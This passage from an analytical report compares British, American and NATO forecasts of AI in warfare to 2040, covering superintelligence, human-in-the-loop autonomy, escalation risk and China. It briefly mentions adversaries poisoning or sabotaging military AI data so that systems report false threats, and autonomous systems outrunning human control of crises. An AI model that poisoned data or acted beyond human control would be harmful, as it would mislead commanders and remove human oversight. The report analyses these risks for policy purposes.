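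The Government Office for Science was already developing scenarios about AI itself in 2023. It published them in April 2025 and updated them in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The ministry thanked the office in the acknowledgements of GST 7, so the two teams had some contact.

Commentators on GST 7 also focused on geopolitics. Allison's UK Defence Journal article, *UK explores possible future where Russia wins, China leads*, took its headline from the third pathway. Peter Olive, the programme's former head, pointed out in Asia Times that GST 7 was the first edition to consider another global conflict. He mentioned AI by name only once, as a technology that might destroy traditional jobs and create new ones.

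### The three kinds of bet in FOEs 2040

FOEs 2040 is about a tenth as long as GST 7 and has a narrower subject. It replaced the UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environment 2035*, which the ministry has withdrawn. The new title is plural because the ministry now thinks 2040 is too uncertain to describe with a single picture.

The Ministry of Defence took the five pathways from GST 7 and asked what each would mean for defence. The report advises force designers on three kinds of bet. They should deal directly with good bets, which appeared in all the futures, and would be prudent to deal with probable bets, which appeared in many. For "high impact, low probability" bets, they should either draw up contingency plans or "consciously accept the risk" of having none.

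AI features in all three lists.

| Development by 2040 | Kind of bet |
|---|---|
| AI becomes a core part of military decision-making | Good |
| People and AI working together outperform individual capabilities | Good |
| Weapons become more autonomous, precise, rapid and remote | Good |
| Better sensors and AI make it harder to hide | Good |
| AI and bioengineering overcome human limitations | Probable |
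| Countries and others respect international law and agree norms for new technology | High impact, low probability |
| Superintelligence replaces AGI, and some adopt it before or more fully than others | High impact, low probability |

The ministry rated a bet good or probable according to how many futures it appeared in, but rated a bet "low probability" because it thought the bet unlikely. The difference matters for AI because the pace of AI progress does not vary between the five pathways. The ministry found that AI would be central to military decisions in all five, so it learned that this conclusion holds whether China or the United States leads the world, but not whether it holds if AI progress stalls in 2028 or greatly understates AI's role if progress accelerates.

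The prediction that "AI will increasingly become a core part of military decision-making" is still sensible to plan for, since armed forces were already using AI to sort intelligence and suggest targets. But it is vague, because it would be correct whether software drafted a headquarters' daily orders for an officer to sign or ran the battle.

In a single line that deserves more attention, the ministry rated it unlikely that countries would both respect established international law and agree on rules for new technology. In 2014 it had also doubted that there would be a worldwide agreement on military robots. A force designer who takes this seriously would prepare for enemies whose autonomous weapons follow few rules.

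### "Feasible by 2040" and "low probability"

The Ministry of Defence gave AI the first entry in its survey of new and disruptive capabilities, ahead of quantum computing, uncrewed systems and hypersonic weapons. It began the entry by calling an "evolution" from AGI to superintelligence "feasible by 2040". Eight pages later, the last of six bets that the ministry marked as high impact and low probability is "Artificial super intelligence replaces artificial general intelligence and is differentially adopted".

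The two statements are consistent, because something can be feasible but unlikely. The bet is also narrower than the first statement. It requires superintelligence to exist, replace AGI and spread unevenly, so that perhaps one country's forces have it and another's do not. If a laboratory built a superintelligent system in 2039 but no army had yet adopted it, the first statement would be right even though the bet had failed.

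But the two statements give different impressions when read separately. The first is on a page with a picture captioned "Artificial super intelligence: challenging human control and public trust in the future of warfare", so a reader of that page would take superintelligence to be a leading concern. An official who read only the key takeaways would find superintelligence in the same list as megacities that become military powers.

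Superintelligence can "evolve" from AGI, or "replace" it, only if AGI already exists, so both statements suggest that the ministry assumed AGI could exist well before 2040. But the ministry did not define AGI, give a date for it or include its arrival among the bets. The report's glossary has an entry for AI but none for AGI or superintelligence.

This matters because, if superintelligence has to follow AGI, its probability by 2040 is the probability of AGI by 2040 multiplied by the probability that superintelligence then follows in time. If "low probability" means 10 per cent for superintelligence by 2040, the chance that it follows AGI in time is about 11 per cent when AGI by 2040 has a probability of 90 per cent, but 50 per cent when AGI has a probability of 20 per cent.

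The ministry's label fits both cases, but a defence planner should act very differently in each. In the first, AGI is close to certain, and the planner should design the forces of 2040 around it and treat superintelligence as a remote possibility. In the second, AGI will probably not arrive by 2040, but if it does, there is an even chance that superintelligence will also arrive by then.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, had already published a similar study that included dates, *Exploring the Future Operating Environment 2035-50* (2024). It uses forecasts from the public and from AI experts. The public's forecasts put a demanding form of AGI, which includes a sense of where its own body is, in 2032, within 4.3 years of a weaker form. The paper then examines what follows if a technology that can outperform people at all tasks is more likely than not to arrive before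 2035 or soon afterwards.

The Special Competitive Studies Project also reported that experts gave human-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance by 2040, 13 years earlier than the 2060 date in a 2022 survey. The experts' actual date was 2047, which is 13 years before 2060. Readers can catch a mistake like this in a dated forecast, but they have nothing to check in the British statement that superintelligence is feasible.

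Readers cannot check the evidence behind the British statement either. The Ministry of Defence calls FOEs 2040 "an evidence-led assessment" on its web page for the report, but the report cites no research on AI. Its only four footnotes explain terms such as the First Island Chain and the G7. GST 7 listed the sources for its AI section, although they were old.

### From approving attacks to starting them

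The Ministry of Defence said people were already giving up some control by moving from approving machines' actions to supervising them. If AI "verifiably outperforms humans", it expected this shift to continue as far as "human-starting-the-loop". It added that people might sometimes be out of the loop altogether.

If a commander sent 60 armed drones to destroy the enemy radars in a valley, an operator in the loop would approve each attack, while an operator on the loop would only watch and call the drones off if necessary. If a human only starts the loop, the commander sets the area, the type of target and a time limit, then launches the drones, and nobody supervises them after that.

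By the usual definition, a human who only starts the loop is already "out of the loop", because nobody takes part once the weapon is running. The ministry listed these as separate categories, so by "out of the loop" it probably meant that the machine also decides when to start. An example would be an air-defence system that detected an apparent attack and fired back at the launch site without an order. The distinction is useful because it separates a person's decision to use force from a machine's, but readers have to infer it.

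The forecast is conditional on AI outperforming people, but the ministry did not say at what task. A system might identify vehicles better than any soldier and still be worse at noticing that the crew had raised a white flag. The ministry also did not say who would verify that AI had outperformed people, or how. Engineers can test a system in exercises and simulations, but a real enemy will look for situations that the tests left out. Proof from combat might take years to arrive, and a government that was losing a war might use the system without it.

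This forecast is quite different from the one in GST 5, where in 2014 the ministry expected Western countries to keep humans in the decision-making loop for ethical reasons, even if others did not. In FOEs 2040 it expected "new approaches" to ethics in war and different rates of adoption around the world, but it did not exempt the West from the shift. If machines prove better than people, the ethical argument may even favour using them. A government could have to explain why it let a tired operator choose targets when a more accurate system was available. The ministry did not make that argument, although its condition suggests it.

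FOEs 2040 also gives a practical reason for allowing machines more freedom. The Ministry of Defence expected forces to be spread over large areas, where it would be harder to locate them all with sensors, and to depend on digital links that an enemy would attack. When the links fail, units may rely on AI for "mission command", in which a commander states the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. For example, if vehicles ordered to hold a bridge until dawn lost contact with headquarters, AI could help their crews decide whether to move, or make the decision itself if there were no crews. The National Intelligence Council had described the same weakness of scattered forces in 2021 but had not proposed this remedy.

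### AI against AI

The ministry's largest addition to its earlier work is an account of how AI could escalate a crisis. It begins with why people might lose trust in an AI system. An enemy might "poison" the system's data by planting false examples in the material it learns from, or manipulate or sabotage the system in other ways. The system could then make bad decisions or report threats that do not exist. Soldiers and ministers who knew this could happen would trust it less.

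The ministry wrote that distrust of AI could also be dangerous, because it could undermine communication between rivals, increase "the risk of errors and premature reaction" and lead to unintended escalation. Suppose a warning system shows incoming missiles. Ministers may fire without cause if they trust a false alarm. If they distrust the system, they may call the other side's leaders, who may be unsure what their own machines have done. With little time and no information they trust, both governments may prefer to act early.

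The Ministry of Defence expected armed forces to respond with more AI, using special algorithms to detect, counter or deceive the enemy's systems. It called this "AI versus AI" and also warned that commanders would find it hard to tell whether a person, a machine or a team of both had decided on an enemy's action. This matters because governments in a crisis read each other's moves as signals. If a warship turns towards a disputed island, the other side may not be able to tell whether the captain ordered the turn as a threat or the navigation software was steering around a storm.

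Civilian machines could add to the confusion. The ministry wrote that the effects of "autonomous logistics swarms", commercial satellites and "civilian AI agents" might look the same as preparations for an attack. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by itself, such as buying goods or managing a network. If thousands of agents working for private companies suddenly bought up fuel and transport near a border, a government might conclude that its neighbour was about to invade. In GST 7 the ministry had worried about criminals and propagandists using AI, but here the machines could do harm even when they worked as their owners intended.

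The ministry also thought that swarms, AI that advises commanders and autonomous weapons "could overmatch human control over pre-conflict escalation management", meaning that machines might push a crisis towards war faster than people could calm it down. It expected decision cycles to shrink from minutes to seconds. Diplomats cannot negotiate in seconds, so if the ministry is right, governments would need to agree in advance on what their machines may do. Yet it rated new norms for technology as low-probability and did not discuss what that implies for the risk of escalation.

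These mechanisms are plausible, but the ministry did not describe a real case of any of them or estimate how likely they were. AI could also make crises safer, because better sensors and faster analysis might help a government recognise that a suspected invasion force was a group of civilian lorries. The ministry expected sensors to improve and leave forces with fewer places to hide, but it did not weigh this benefit against the risk of confusion.

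### What changed in 18 months

The two reports differ partly because they have different purposes. GST 7 covers the whole world until 2055, including topics such as the Antarctic and the film industry. FOEs 2040 covers military operations until 2040, so one would expect it to say more about weapons. But this does not explain why only FOEs 2040, which has the shorter horizon, mentions superintelligence. If the ministry thought superintelligence was feasible by 2040, it had even more reason to discuss it in a report that looks 15 years further ahead. The most likely explanation is that the ministry changed its mind, or became more willing to raise the subject in public, as AI systems improved between 2024 and 2026.

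The ministry's view of how forces would adopt new technology changed less. GST 7 predicted gradual change because procurement is slow and money is short. FOEs 2040 said that gradual adoption of "seemingly revolutionary technology" might be "more possible" for forces that work within policy and regulation. It predicted that old equipment would remain in use alongside rapid technological change, and could become an advantage if an enemy disabled the newer systems. It also predicted that large numbers of cheap machines would defeat some of the most advanced ones.

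But FOEs 2040 also makes a plausible prediction that makes slow adoption look risky. The Ministry of Defence wrote that how quickly air forces field and adapt new equipment will determine which equipment remains "credible, resilient and relevant". If an air force takes 15 years to bring in a new drone, the drone could be outdated by the time it enters service. The ministry had described British procurement delays in 2024, but it did not say how British forces would become fast enough.

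FOEs 2040 kept the five scenarios, or pathways, from GST 7. The ministry added superintelligence to its list of risks but did not add a scenario for studying it. The Government Office for Science has scenarios that might fill this gap. In its June 2026 update, the office wrote that the most advanced AI systems had already transformed software development and cybersecurity. A defence team could combine those scenarios with the ministry's pathways and ask, for example, how a war in a divided world would go if only one side had such systems.

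## Why was the 2025 Global Trends report withheld, and what has the United States published since 2022?

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) did not publish its draft of the 2025 edition of *Global Trends*. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, said the draft violated professional standards and promoted a political agenda. Former officials said the real reason it was withheld was climate change. Neither side mentioned the draft's AI content in its public account. ODNI has continued to publish an annual threat assessment, which covered AI in war more extensively in 2026 than in 2025, but it looks mainly one year ahead.

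### Two accounts of the decision

In August 2025 Gabbard announced a reorganisation called "ODNI 2.0", which she expected to shrink her office by nearly half and save more than $700 million a year. The plan included abolishing the Strategic Futures Group, the unit that wrote *Global Trends*. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the plan, Gabbard's team reviewed the draft 2025 report and found that its authors had broken "professional analytic tradecraft standards" to promote political aims at odds with every one of the president's priorities for national security.

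Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the tradecraft standards for all US intelligence agencies. Analysts must describe their sources, explain how uncertain they are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. An analyst who wrote that drought would cause a particular war in 2035, without giving evidence or considering another outcome, would break several of these rules. ODNI did not say which standards the draft broke or quote a passage that did so, so nobody outside the government can check the charge.

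The complaint about the president's priorities does not show that the draft's analysis was poor, because a forecast that demand for oil will fall may be sound even if the government promotes oil. The same directive requires analysis to be independent of political considerations. Authors would break that rule if they used a forecast to argue for a policy, and so would a director who suppressed a forecast because it was inconvenient. The National Intelligence Council wrote in the 2021 edition that it considered "how we could be wrong" and did not advocate policies. Readers cannot tell whether the council did the same in the 2025 draft without seeing it.

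The former officials told The New York Times that the material on climate change had become an obstacle to the Trump administration's agenda and its messages in support of fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that *Global Trends* had ever pursued a political agenda and called Gabbard's criticism of the staff "basically offensive and wrong". Sullivan was not a neutral witness, since much of the work on the draft took place while he was in office.

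Gabbard's other decisions make the climate explanation plausible. Her 2025 threat assessment and her testimony to the Senate did not list climate change as a threat, according to Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025). Dan Coats, a director of national intelligence in Trump's first term, had included it. The assessment does mention melting sea ice, but as something that opens Arctic shipping routes.

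Both accounts could be partly right. The draft may have had weak passages on climate, and reviewers who disliked the subject may have looked harder for them. But if climate had been the only problem, Gabbard could have ordered a new chapter and published the rest. Instead, she abolished the whole unit and told IARPA, which funds research for the agencies, to work on near-term problems rather than "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". This suggests she also saw less value in long-range work generally.

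### What is known about AI in the draft

No public account describes how the draft treated AI. In 2021 the National Intelligence Council gave no date for AGI. The 2025 edition would have been the first in the American series since ChatGPT appeared, so it would have shown whether the council had changed its view, as the British did.

Paul Pillar, a former member of the council, wrote in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a column reposted by QOSHE, that the 2025 edition was "already drafted" when Gabbard stopped it. There is no evidence that AI influenced her decision. Whatever the council had concluded about AI probably stayed unpublished because of a dispute about other subjects.

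Critics have named AI as one of the subjects on which government analysis will suffer. The Center for Climate & Security (2026) quoted an earlier article arguing that destroying the government's capacity to analyse future trends, including AI, "puts U.S. national security at risk". The article did not claim knowledge of the draft's contents.

### New directors in 2026

Gabbard stepped down in June 2026. Her acting successor, Bill Pulte, ordered further layoffs. On 28 July he announced a 30 per cent staff reduction, with a fifth and "near final" round of dismissals under way (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as director that week, and he was due to take over on 3 August (The Jerusalem Post, *New US Director of National Intelligence to take over on Monday*).

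Clayton has reversed some of his predecessors' decisions. Palmer's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (2026) reports that he wants the office to return to its "traditional" functions, such as coordinating the 18 intelligence agencies. He removed a team that Gabbard had set up to declassify old files, and halted plans for a firing range and a private dining room. By November he was asking some dismissed employees to come back, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). *Global Trends* is not among the projects he is reported to have revived.

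If the series were revived, the next edition would be due in 2029, early in the next presidential term. To have three years to prepare, as the 2021 team did, a team would have had to start in early 2026, when Gabbard was still director. Clayton could publish the existing draft much sooner, but its passages on AI would be at least a year and a half old.

In March 2025, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's small long-range office, and asked for a plan to rebuild it around his own priorities. World Politics Review's *The National Intelligence Council Paints a Grim Future of 'Disruption'* (2017) had named the office, along with the National Intelligence Council, as one of the few parts of the government designed to look far ahead. Even before the order, the office was no substitute for *Global Trends*, because most of its studies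 are classified.

### AI in the annual threat assessments

ODNI must by law give Congress the Annual Threat Assessment. Unlike *Global Trends*, the assessment is the agreed view of the intelligence agencies. It covers threats "primarily during the next year".

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) is arranged mostly by country and discusses AI mainly under China and Russia. The agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Under Directive 203, "almost certainly" means a probability of 95 to 99 per cent. This judgement is about China's aim, and the agencies did not estimate how likely China was to achieve it.

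The agencies also thought that the Chinese armed forces probably (a likelihood of 55 to 80 per cent) planned to use large language models to create fake news, imitate people and "enable attack networks". China was pursuing "intelligent weapons" as well, but the agencies did not describe these weapons or give a date for them.

Russia was further behind. The agencies described its military uses of AI as "nascent", and their main battlefield example was AI-enabled equipment for stopping drones in Ukraine. They expected AI to improve Russian tactics in any future war with the United States or NATO. Russia was held back partly by its chip factories, which could make chips only down to 65 nanometres, a mid-2000s technology, while China could make some at 7 nanometres.

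A year later, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) gave AI its own section, called it "a defining technology for the 21st century" and placed it alongside quantum computing. It said armed forces had already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and streamline decisions, which marked "a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare". In future, AI might also help design weapons, support cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous.

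| Subject | 2025 assessment | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Place of AI | Mainly under China and Russia | A section of its own |
| AI in combat | Russian anti-drone equipment in Ukraine | Targeting and decisions in recent conflicts |
| China's aim | Most influential AI power by 2030 | Global AI leader by 2030 |
| AI and disinformation | Chinese AI news anchors, Russian deepfakes | Not covered in the AI section |
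| Human control of AI | Not discussed under China or Russia | "Essential" |

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the assessment gives AI greater prominence but "skips disinformation". In 2025 the agencies had reported that pro-China accounts used AI-generated news anchors to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion. Such campaigns are unlikely to have stopped within a year, so the omission probably reflects the office's priorities more than a change in the threat.

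In a short passage on human control, the agencies wrote that it was essential for humans to "maintain control of the machines", and that the risks of AI autonomy needed careful engineering before armed forces and intelligence agencies deployed such systems widely. They did not specify what control would require. A rule that a person must approve every attack would qualify, and so might a rule that a person must be able to switch the system off.

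The agencies wrote that "the fundamental principles of warfare are unchanged" three pages after describing a significant shift in modern warfare. Both statements can be true, because an army still has to find its enemy and keep its own troops supplied, even if software now finds the enemy in seconds. But neither statement gives much help to a planner who wants to know how many tanks to replace with drones.

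The most useful evidence about pace comes from Ukraine. The agencies wrote that remotely operated and autonomous weapons had sped up tactical adaptation there, with each side devising new measures and countermeasures "in the span of weeks". For example, if one side jams the radio frequency that the other's drones use, the other may switch within a month to a new frequency or to software that needs no radio link. The agencies also expected many armed forces to be able to watch and target an enemy in real time by combining uncrewed systems with commercial satellite images and AI.

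The agencies added that expensive weapons cannot be replaced quickly enough in a long, intense war, and that some combatants had made up for their weapons' simplicity by mass-producing them. The council had made a similar point in 2021 about advanced weapons running out, but by 2026 the agencies could base it on events in Ukraine.

ODNI sometimes looks beyond its one-year horizon. In the 2026 assessment, the agencies projected that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They made no comparable projection for AI, partly because missiles are easier to count. Analysts can photograph a factory, estimate its output and multiply by nine years, but they have no equivalent method for software. The agencies could still have projected something countable, such as the number of rival drones that will be able to attack without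 a radio link.

The AI section mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In the same month, March 2026, the British Ministry of Defence judged superintelligence feasible by 2040. The two governments share a great deal of intelligence, so the difference probably comes more from the documents' time horizons than from different evidence.

### The Air Force and the Army War College

Parts of the US armed forces have published longer-range work. The Air Force's *Global Futures Report* of 2023 uses several scenarios to explore how forces might fight in 2040. It resembles *Global Trends* in method more than the threat assessments do, but its purpose is narrower. An air force needs to know which aircraft and bases will survive in each future, and has less reason to ask whether AI will change which countries can afford aircraft or which alliances will last.

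Students at the Army War College, a school for senior officers, have attached percentages to their forecasts. For example, they gave a 71 to 85 per cent chance that human-machine integration (people and AI systems working closely together) will reshape warfare between 2030 and 2040. These studies are coursework, not Army policy, and they don't carry the authority of an intelligence assessment.

The official reports could still copy the students' method. If students make 20 forecasts at about 78 per cent each, 15 or 16 should come true. If only eight do, the students were overconfident, and later students can learn from that. This works only if people can agree whether each forecast came true, and "reshape warfare" is too vague for that. A forecast that at least three countries will have units with more armed robots than soldiers by 2040 would be much easier to score.

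### What a one-year horizon leaves out

The threat assessments cover the present and the near future. They report that AI already influences targeting, that China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that tactics in Ukraine change within weeks. A commander preparing troops for next year needs this kind of information.

The annual assessments cover threats "during the next year", so they do not address the questions the US Navy faces when it orders a submarine that will enter service in the late 2030s and serve into the 2070s. The navy has to consider whether AI and cheap sensors will make submarines easy to find, and whether a submarine will still need a crew. It also matters whether AGI arrives in 2030, when the navy could still change the design, or in 2045, when the submarine would already be at sea.

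Slow changes are also easy to miss in a yearly report. If 10 per cent of a rival's attack drones could choose targets by themselves in 2026 and the share grew by five percentage points a year, it would reach 60 per cent by 2036, though no single year's increase would look alarming. A 20-year assessment would start from the later figure and cover its effects on the balance of power, the risk of accidental war and allies who could not keep up.

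It is reasonable to prefer annual reports on AI, because the technology changes so quickly that parts of a report published in early 2025 would have been out of date by the end of that year, and the next edition would not have appeared until 2029. ODNI was able to give AI its own section after only 12 months. The withheld edition also might not have answered the navy's questions, since the 2021 edition did not. The best arrangement would be a long-range assessment with an annual update of its chapter on AI.

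Officials may have long-range studies of AI that the public cannot see. In the 2026 assessment, ODNI wrote that the National Intelligence Council was ready to give policymakers more information "in a classified setting". Classified studies may be enough for a navy, but they do not help allied governments without access, or companies and researchers who could point out mistakes.

Some of the public work has moved to think tanks. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, a private organisation, published *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey of foreign policy experts on how the most advanced AI, and the rules governments might make for it, would affect the world order by 2035. AI is the starting point of its four scenarios, which was not the case in the American edition of 2021 or the British one of 2024. But the survey looks only nine years ahead, and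 a think tank cannot draw on secret intelligence about what the Chinese and Russian armed forces are building.

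## Did NATO's technology forecasts change their view of AI between 2020 and 2025?

NATO's scientists were less sceptical about AI in 2025 than in 2020. They dropped a warning that AI research might be stalling and stopped calling human-level AI unlikely within 20 years. But they stopped publishing separate ratings for AI and for autonomous systems, so readers cannot measure how far the scientists' view moved.

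The forecasts come from the NATO Science and Technology Organization, which coordinates thousands of defence scientists in member and partner countries. It published 20-year outlooks in March 2020, March 2023 and April 2025. Unlike the American *Global Trends* series, its public series includes editions published after ChatGPT's release. The organization writes the outlooks to advise NATO's leaders on technology, but they are not NATO's official position.

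### How the scientists made the three outlooks

*Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* (Reding and Eaton, 2020) combined the results of two 2018 workshops, forecasts by other organisations and almost 100 "technology watch cards". On each card, a NATO research panel assesses how mature a technology is and what it might do for armed forces. The cards were current only to February 2019, so part of the evidence was a year old at publication.

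Reding and Eaton divided eight technologies into narrower focus areas and gave each area four ratings. The first was its expected impact on something such as a weapon's speed, range or accuracy. An improvement of 10 to 50 per cent counted as moderate, 50 to 100 per cent as high, and anything greater as revolutionary. A new engine that raised a drone's range from 100 to 130 kilometres would have a moderate impact, while one that raised it to 220 kilometres would have a revolutionary impact. Allowing a force to do something previously impossible also counted as revolutionary. Reding and Eaton admitted that the scale was "somewhat subjective and imprecise".

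The second rating was technical readiness, on a scale devised by NASA that runs from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when a system has worked in real missions. The third was public attention, judged partly from Google searches and partly from the "hype cycle" of the consultancy Gartner. In that cycle, a new technology triggers interest, raises expectations too high, disappoints and finally settles into ordinary use. The last rating was the year by which the technology was expected to be fully mature.

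Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues (2023) had more evidence for *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043*. They surveyed NATO's research network, reviewed more than 4,000 publications and used a computer model to look for patterns in millions of scientific papers. They also had the results of a February 2021 online game in which more than 200 officers, officials, researchers and people from industry tried out new technologies in four military scenarios.

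This edition came out four months after ChatGPT, but its watch cards were current only to October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared. The authors described it as an update of the 2020 edition. It is therefore safer to treat it as a forecast made just before ChatGPT than as a response to it. The authors already knew about generative AI, since they used the image generator Stable Diffusion for some of their illustrations.

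NATO released its Science & Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* on 9 April 2025. The public volume has about 40 pages of text, compared with about 120 in 2020. The team again surveyed the research network, held two workshops in 2024 and used AI tools to help analyse national strategies and think-tank studies. The acknowledgements include the British defence laboratory, the Italian arms company Leonardo and the Belgian branch of PwC but, like those in the British and American reports, no company whose main business is building AI models.

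*A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, a critique in a defence journal, lists "methodological opacity" among five weaknesses of the edition. The criticism is fair, because the public volume describes its methods in half a page and omits both the number of experts who answered the surveys and the questions they were asked.

### The ratings, and why they cannot be compared

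In 2020, Reding and Eaton rated AI and autonomy as follows.

| Technology | Focus area | Impact | Public attention | Readiness (1–9) | Mature by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Advanced algorithms | Revolutionary | High expectations | 4 | 2030 |
| AI | Applied AI | Revolutionary | High expectations | 6 | 2030 |
| AI | Close human-machine partnership | High | First interest | 4 | 2035 |
| Autonomy | Autonomous systems | Revolutionary | High expectations | 6 | 2025 |
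| Autonomy | Human-machine teaming | Revolutionary | First interest | 4 | 2030 |
| Autonomy | Autonomous behaviour, such as swarming | High | High expectations | 4 | 2030 |
| Autonomy | Countermeasures | High | Disillusionment | 5 | 2025 |

The 2025 date for autonomous systems seems bold and at odds with a passage in which Reding and Eaton expected fully autonomous systems to develop "slower than anticipated". They defined autonomy as a range that begins with full human control, so a drone that flies itself between points chosen by an operator might meet the table's forecast without being fully autonomous. A planner who read only the table could easily have expected far more autonomy by 2025 than Reding and Eaton did.

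The readiness scale also suits AI badly. In both the 2020 and 2023 editions, level 7 means that a prototype has worked "in a space environment", wording left over from NASA. A rocket engine that passes such a test will probably keep working in the same conditions, but image-recognition software may still fail in unfamiliar surroundings, and its developer may replace it a few months later. Reding and colleagues noted that similar scales existed for algorithms and machine learning, but kept NASA's.

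| Feature | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 (public volume) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Eight technologies | Ten technologies | Six "macro trends" |
| AI | Separate | Separate | One trend with quantum technology |
| Autonomy | Separate | Separate, with robotics | Not a trend of its own |
| Impact | Moderate, high or revolutionary | Same scale; results mostly from 2020, plus a survey | 0 to 10 |
| Readiness | NASA scale | NASA scale | None |
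| Public attention | Five stages | Dropped | None |
| Maturity | A year for each focus area | Time to reach level 9 | A place between 2025 and 2045 on a chart |

The 2023 impact ratings are a poor test of whether opinion had changed, because they come mainly from the 2020 edition. An unchanged AI rating might mean only that nobody had reconsidered it.

The 2025 ratings cannot be compared with the earlier ones because they combine AI and quantum technology into a single score and timeline, although the NATO Science & Technology Organization itself called AI "substantially more mature". If experts expected AI to mature in 2030 and quantum technology in 2040, an average of 2035 would be wrong for both.

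*Science and technology trends*, an account from Wilton Park, a British conference centre for diplomats and officials, describes the scientist's job as giving "a best estimate" of when each capability will mature. NATO's 2025 public volume gives no such estimate for AI alone. NATO may have included one in the classified second volume, which contains recommendations on equipment.

### From a possible plateau to a race

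Without the ratings, the best evidence is what the scientists wrote. In March 2020, two months before OpenAI published GPT-3, Reding and Eaton saw "early indications that AI research is reaching a plateau". They mentioned fears of another "AI winter", a period in which progress slows and investors lose interest.

NATO's 2020 forecast defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "human-level generalised intelligent behaviour". It called AGI a "perhaps even chimeric goal" and considered it unlikely by 2040. A year later, the US National Intelligence Council, also looking ahead to 2040, said only that the emergence of AGI was unclear.

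The 2020 forecast predicted both a plateau in AI and a revolutionary impact, and the two are compatible. If AI research had stopped in 2020, armed forces could still have spent ten years putting existing methods into sensors, supply systems and headquarters. The forecast was cautious about how quickly AI would improve, but predicted large effects from its adoption.

In 2025 the NATO Science & Technology Organization expressed no such doubts about research. It described a "race for AI and quantum superiority" and reported that the use of AI had "surged within the past year". It expected the competition to accelerate, though it said shortages of good data, electricity, skilled people and elements such as gallium and germanium could hold developers back.

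The 2025 edition has one sentence on AGI. After predicting that generative AI would transform scientific research, the organisation wrote that the effects of AGI would be "even more revolutionary" if anyone developed it. It did not define AGI, date it or say how likely it was. The new wording leaves more possibilities open than the 2020 forecast, which readers will be able to check in 2040, but it is less useful because no event could prove it wrong.

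Apart from its use in research, the organisation discussed generative AI mostly as a source of disinformation. It warned that large language models could write persuasive propaganda with little human editing. Reding and Eaton had already written about faked video and audio in 2020, but by 2025 the tools were cheap and available to anyone. The public volume does not discuss how a military headquarters might use language models, such as to draft orders or summarise intelligence reports.

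### AI in command

The 2020 edition contains short imagined uses of technology, called "conjecture cards". In one, a virtual adviser gives a commander "human-like reasoning and advice" in real time. The cards were prompts for discussion, but Reding and Eaton also expected AI to recommend courses of action. They thought people would still make the final decision in the short and medium term. An enemy with fewer legal and ethical limits might use AI throughout the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

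By 2025, the NATO Science & Technology Organization described part of this as already happening, writing that AI "already provides critical real-time decision support for military leaders". It said that allied armed forces require a human in the loop because AI is still imperfect, for example because algorithms can be biased. This is a weaker reason for human control than law or ethics, because it would no longer apply if the technology became good enough. The claim that allied forces require a human in the loop is also too broad if it covers weapons. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always mean that a person approves each attack.

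The organisation warned that relying too heavily on AI could cause fighting to escalate. It also reported that experts doubted whether the usual ways of communicating in a crisis could cope with the risks from AI. Its source was a 2024 article in the online publication Lawfare about the views of Chinese scholars, which suggests that specialists on both sides of a possible conflict share the worry.

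### Autonomous systems

In 2020, Reding and Eaton had high hopes for autonomous machines, describing a future in which every ship acts as a task group and every aircraft as a squadron. They described every soldier as acting as a company, usually 100 people or more, in one chapter, but as a squad, usually about ten, in an appendix. The difference shows how loosely even a technical forecast can describe the size of an effect.

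NATO's forecasters were more cautious about the uncrewed systems of their own time, most of which still had remote operators. They wrote that these systems increased both the number of people a force needed and the mental strain on them. A drone without a pilot on board may still need a pilot on the ground, someone to watch the video and a crew to maintain it. The forecasters expected forces to save personnel only when machines could do more without help, and thought that systems with limited autonomy would be useful before fully autonomous ones.

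In 2020 autonomy and AI had much the same standing, with two "revolutionary" ratings each. In 2025 the NATO Science & Technology Organization accepted that autonomy would affect as many fields as AI and quantum technology, but judged those two "less predictable and more disruptive" in the long term. This is the clearest sign that the scientists considered AI more important than they had in 2020, because the comparison is between technologies in the same edition and does not depend on a rating scale.

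### Companies and China

In 2020, Reding and Eaton already called business the main force behind AI, but they saw companies chiefly as a source of technology that armed forces could adapt. In 2025, the NATO Science & Technology Organization also described companies as a risk. It warned that dependence on commercial suppliers could leave forces vulnerable in a war against a comparable enemy, and that companies might use coercion to make customers more dependent. For example, a company whose software sorts an army's drone video could raise its price or withdraw the service in the middle of a war.

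China was also a concern before ChatGPT. The 2020 edition mentions the Chinese government's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. It also has a chart in which 85 per cent of Chinese companies were testing or using AI, compared with 51 per cent of American ones.

The 2025 edition has much more evidence, and most of it is about research. The United States spent $806 billion on research and development of all kinds in 2021 and China spent $668 billion, whereas in 2009 American spending was more than twice China's. The organisation divided AI research into six areas, five of which the United States had traditionally led. Between 2019 and 2023, China overtook the United States in highly cited publications in all five, although more of the leading researchers in those areas still worked for American employers than for Chinese ones.

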